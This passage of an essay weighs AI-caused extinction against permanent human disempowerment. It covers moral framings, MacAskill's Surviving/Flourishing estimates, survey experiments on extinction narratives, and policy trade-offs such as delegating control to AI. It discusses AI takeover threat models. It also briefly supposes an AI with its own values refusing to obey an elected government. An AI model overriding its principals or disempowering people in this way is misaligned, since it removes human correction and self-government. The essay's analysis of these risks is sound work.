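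On such a theory, timing matters a great deal. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and that extinction would come in 10 years and a complete loss of self-government in 30. Extinction would shorten their life by 30 years, which is an expected loss of about seven months if its probability is 2%. The loss of self-government would make their last 10 years 30% worse, which is equivalent to an expected loss of less than four months if its probability is 10%. Extinction is then the more serious risk, and a good chance of recovery in 200 years makes no difference, because nobody alive today would see it. If AI rule also brought better medicine, people alive today might gain from it overall.

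Extinction may not be bad at all under theories that give strong priority to preventing suffering. Greaves adds that some writers would welcome it because of the harm people do to other species. She expects even these writers to consider a totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. For them, a permanent loss of self-government could easily be worse than extinction, because people who cannot change how they are ruled have no way to stop cruelty.

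The ranking also changes if self-rule is valuable apart from welfare. Suppose it accounts for half the value of the future. Capacity loss would then destroy that half and, as before, 30% of the other half, for a total of 65%. The expected loss would be 6.5%, or 3.25% with an even chance of recovery. Both figures exceed the expected loss from extinction, which stays at 2% because extinction already destroys everything.

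Someone might instead see self-rule as a right rather than a good to be added up. A takeover would then wrong everyone living under it, however pleasant their lives were, while an asteroid that killed everyone would violate nobody's right to self-rule. This view makes it easier to explain why benevolent AI rule is wrong, but it gives no figure to compare with the badness of extinction. A government would still have to decide how many deaths to risk to protect that right.

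### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought has made the most developed argument for looking beyond survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "Surviving", the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if it avoids that loss. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

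As an illustration close to his own views, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future, if humanity survives, at 10% of the best feasible. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of reaching that future by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would give humanity an 80% chance of gaining the other 90%, an expected gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

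MacAskill also argues that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable, so its future may be worse than average. He thinks fewer people work on improving the future if humanity survives than on preventing extinction, since most people have selfish as well as moral reasons to prevent a disaster in their own lifetimes.

Despite the ratio of 36, he claims only that work on improving the far future is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He is unsure how much anyone can do to improve the far future, and considers this the strongest objection. The ratio also depends heavily on the low value he gives to futures in which humanity survives. Someone who thought that a peaceful and prosperous world would already achieve 80% of what is possible would calculate the same gain, 16%, from solving either problem.

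The series only partly supports the capacity-based view. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive because he has in mind the loss of nearly all value. A milder loss of capacity, such as the 30% in the table, would reduce Flourishing instead. But preventing that loss would close only a small part of the gap he describes, since people could keep all their capacities and still use them badly.

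In MacAskill's series, the idea closest to this risk is "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever these turn out to be. In a viatopia many futures remain open, people with different moral views can flourish, and society makes major decisions after careful thought. A humanity that could no longer judge evidence or change its institutions would struggle to reach one. In the series, however, these abilities matter because of the outcomes they lead to. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems with the right moral views could achieve a near-best future. MacAskill also leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process, the question that matters most to anyone who values self-rule for its own sake.

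### Whether to widen the term

The main argument against using "existential risk" more broadly is that it would make a warning everyone understands less clear. Benthall was right to ask what could be "similarly bad", because the Anthropic researcher who used the phrase had not named an example. Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for outcomes in which everyone continues to exist. She keeps it because other writers use it, and suggests that what is at stake may be the existence of a flourishing future. As the surveys show, the broad use can make estimates less useful, because a government can learn little about either of two outcomes from an estimate that covers both.

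Supporters reply that a narrow term hides dangers that arrive without deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe would not include a permanent takeover that killed nobody. News reports can also present a warning about loss of control as a warning about extinction. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026). The report's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, mentions only extinction, although people could lose control of AI irreversibly and survive.

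The clarity of the extinction warning may also matter less than its defenders assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They found that people worried more about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. These findings do little to support widening the term "existential risk", because the permanent loss of self-government is about as remote from most people's daily lives as extinction is.

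With the invented figures, an outcome less than a third as bad as extinction can deserve more attention if it is five times as likely. An outcome may therefore belong in the same discussion as extinction without being about as bad, contrary to the assumption behind Benthall's question. Writers could refer to "extinction" and "permanent disempowerment" separately and give an estimate for each, which would keep the warning about extinction clear without leaving out the other danger.

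### Whether warnings of extinction distract from other harms

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing. A 2023 Nature editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* replies to it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' fears that preoccupation with speculative futures will push aside research and regulation on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. If the critics are right, capacity loss might be neglected too, because its early stages look more like ordinary problems in courts and schools than like the end of the world.

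Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

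Headlines about existential threats from AI raised people's rating of its ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many tests (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

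This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not stop people from caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint, which is about where legislators, journalists and funders put their time and money over several years. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments in early 2024, before the much heavier coverage of September 2026. No group in the experiments read about a gradual loss of judgment or self-government, so nobody yet knows whether warnings about extinction make people more or less concerned about that loss.

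### Measures that help with both risks, and measures that trade one for the other

Slowing the development of the most powerful AI systems would probably reduce both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a mass-death catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts also expect more democracies to fail if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agree that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. MacAskill lists slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The main drawback would be a delay in benefits such as new medicines, which matters most under moral theories in which only people alive today count.

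Sridharan proposes that regulators check whether people can audit an AI system, test it under stress, withdraw its access and stop it. These checks could prevent a deadly accident as well as a slow loss of control. They depend on staff who can still recognise a fault, so training people to work without AI would also serve both aims.

Some measures against extinction need not involve AI. Benthall points out that if someone used AI to design a lethal virus, the immediate hazard would be the virus. Anyone who takes that danger seriously should want stronger public health institutions and laws that deter people from making such viruses by any method. Better hospitals and disease monitoring would reduce the risk of extinction without taking any decisions away from people.

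Conflicts arise when safety depends on giving someone or something more power. A government might allow only one or two closely supervised companies to build advanced AI, so that fewer people could misuse it. This might prevent a terrorist attack, but it would make it easier for those companies or that government to dominate everyone else. An expert quoted in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* warned that concentrated power reinforces itself and is difficult to reverse by technical means alone. Releasing powerful models to everyone would spread power more widely but could put weapons within reach of more people.

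The values of AI systems present a similar choice. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good values of its own as well as being "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction from people. Such a system might refuse to help a general overthrow an elected government, but it might also refuse to obey that government when the system disagreed with the voters.

The sharpest conflict is over handing AI systems control to prevent disasters. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. The case for delegation might be stronger for a system that detects engineered viruses and can close laboratories and airports within minutes, before any committee could meet.

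Suppose this system cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, but raised the chance of capacity loss from 10% to 15% because governments came to rely on it for other decisions. If capacity loss were permanent and destroyed 30% of the future's value, the system would prevent an expected loss of 1% of the future's value but add one of 1.5%, so the government should reject it. If people had an even chance of taking the decisions back, the added loss would fall to 0.75%, and the government should accept it.

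How easily people can take power back matters as much as how much they hand over. A parliament could limit an AI system's authority to disease outbreaks and let that authority expire every two years unless members voted to renew it. The vote would soon become a formality if nobody knew how to contain an outbreak without the system, so the country would also need a team of epidemiologists who regularly practised with it switched off.
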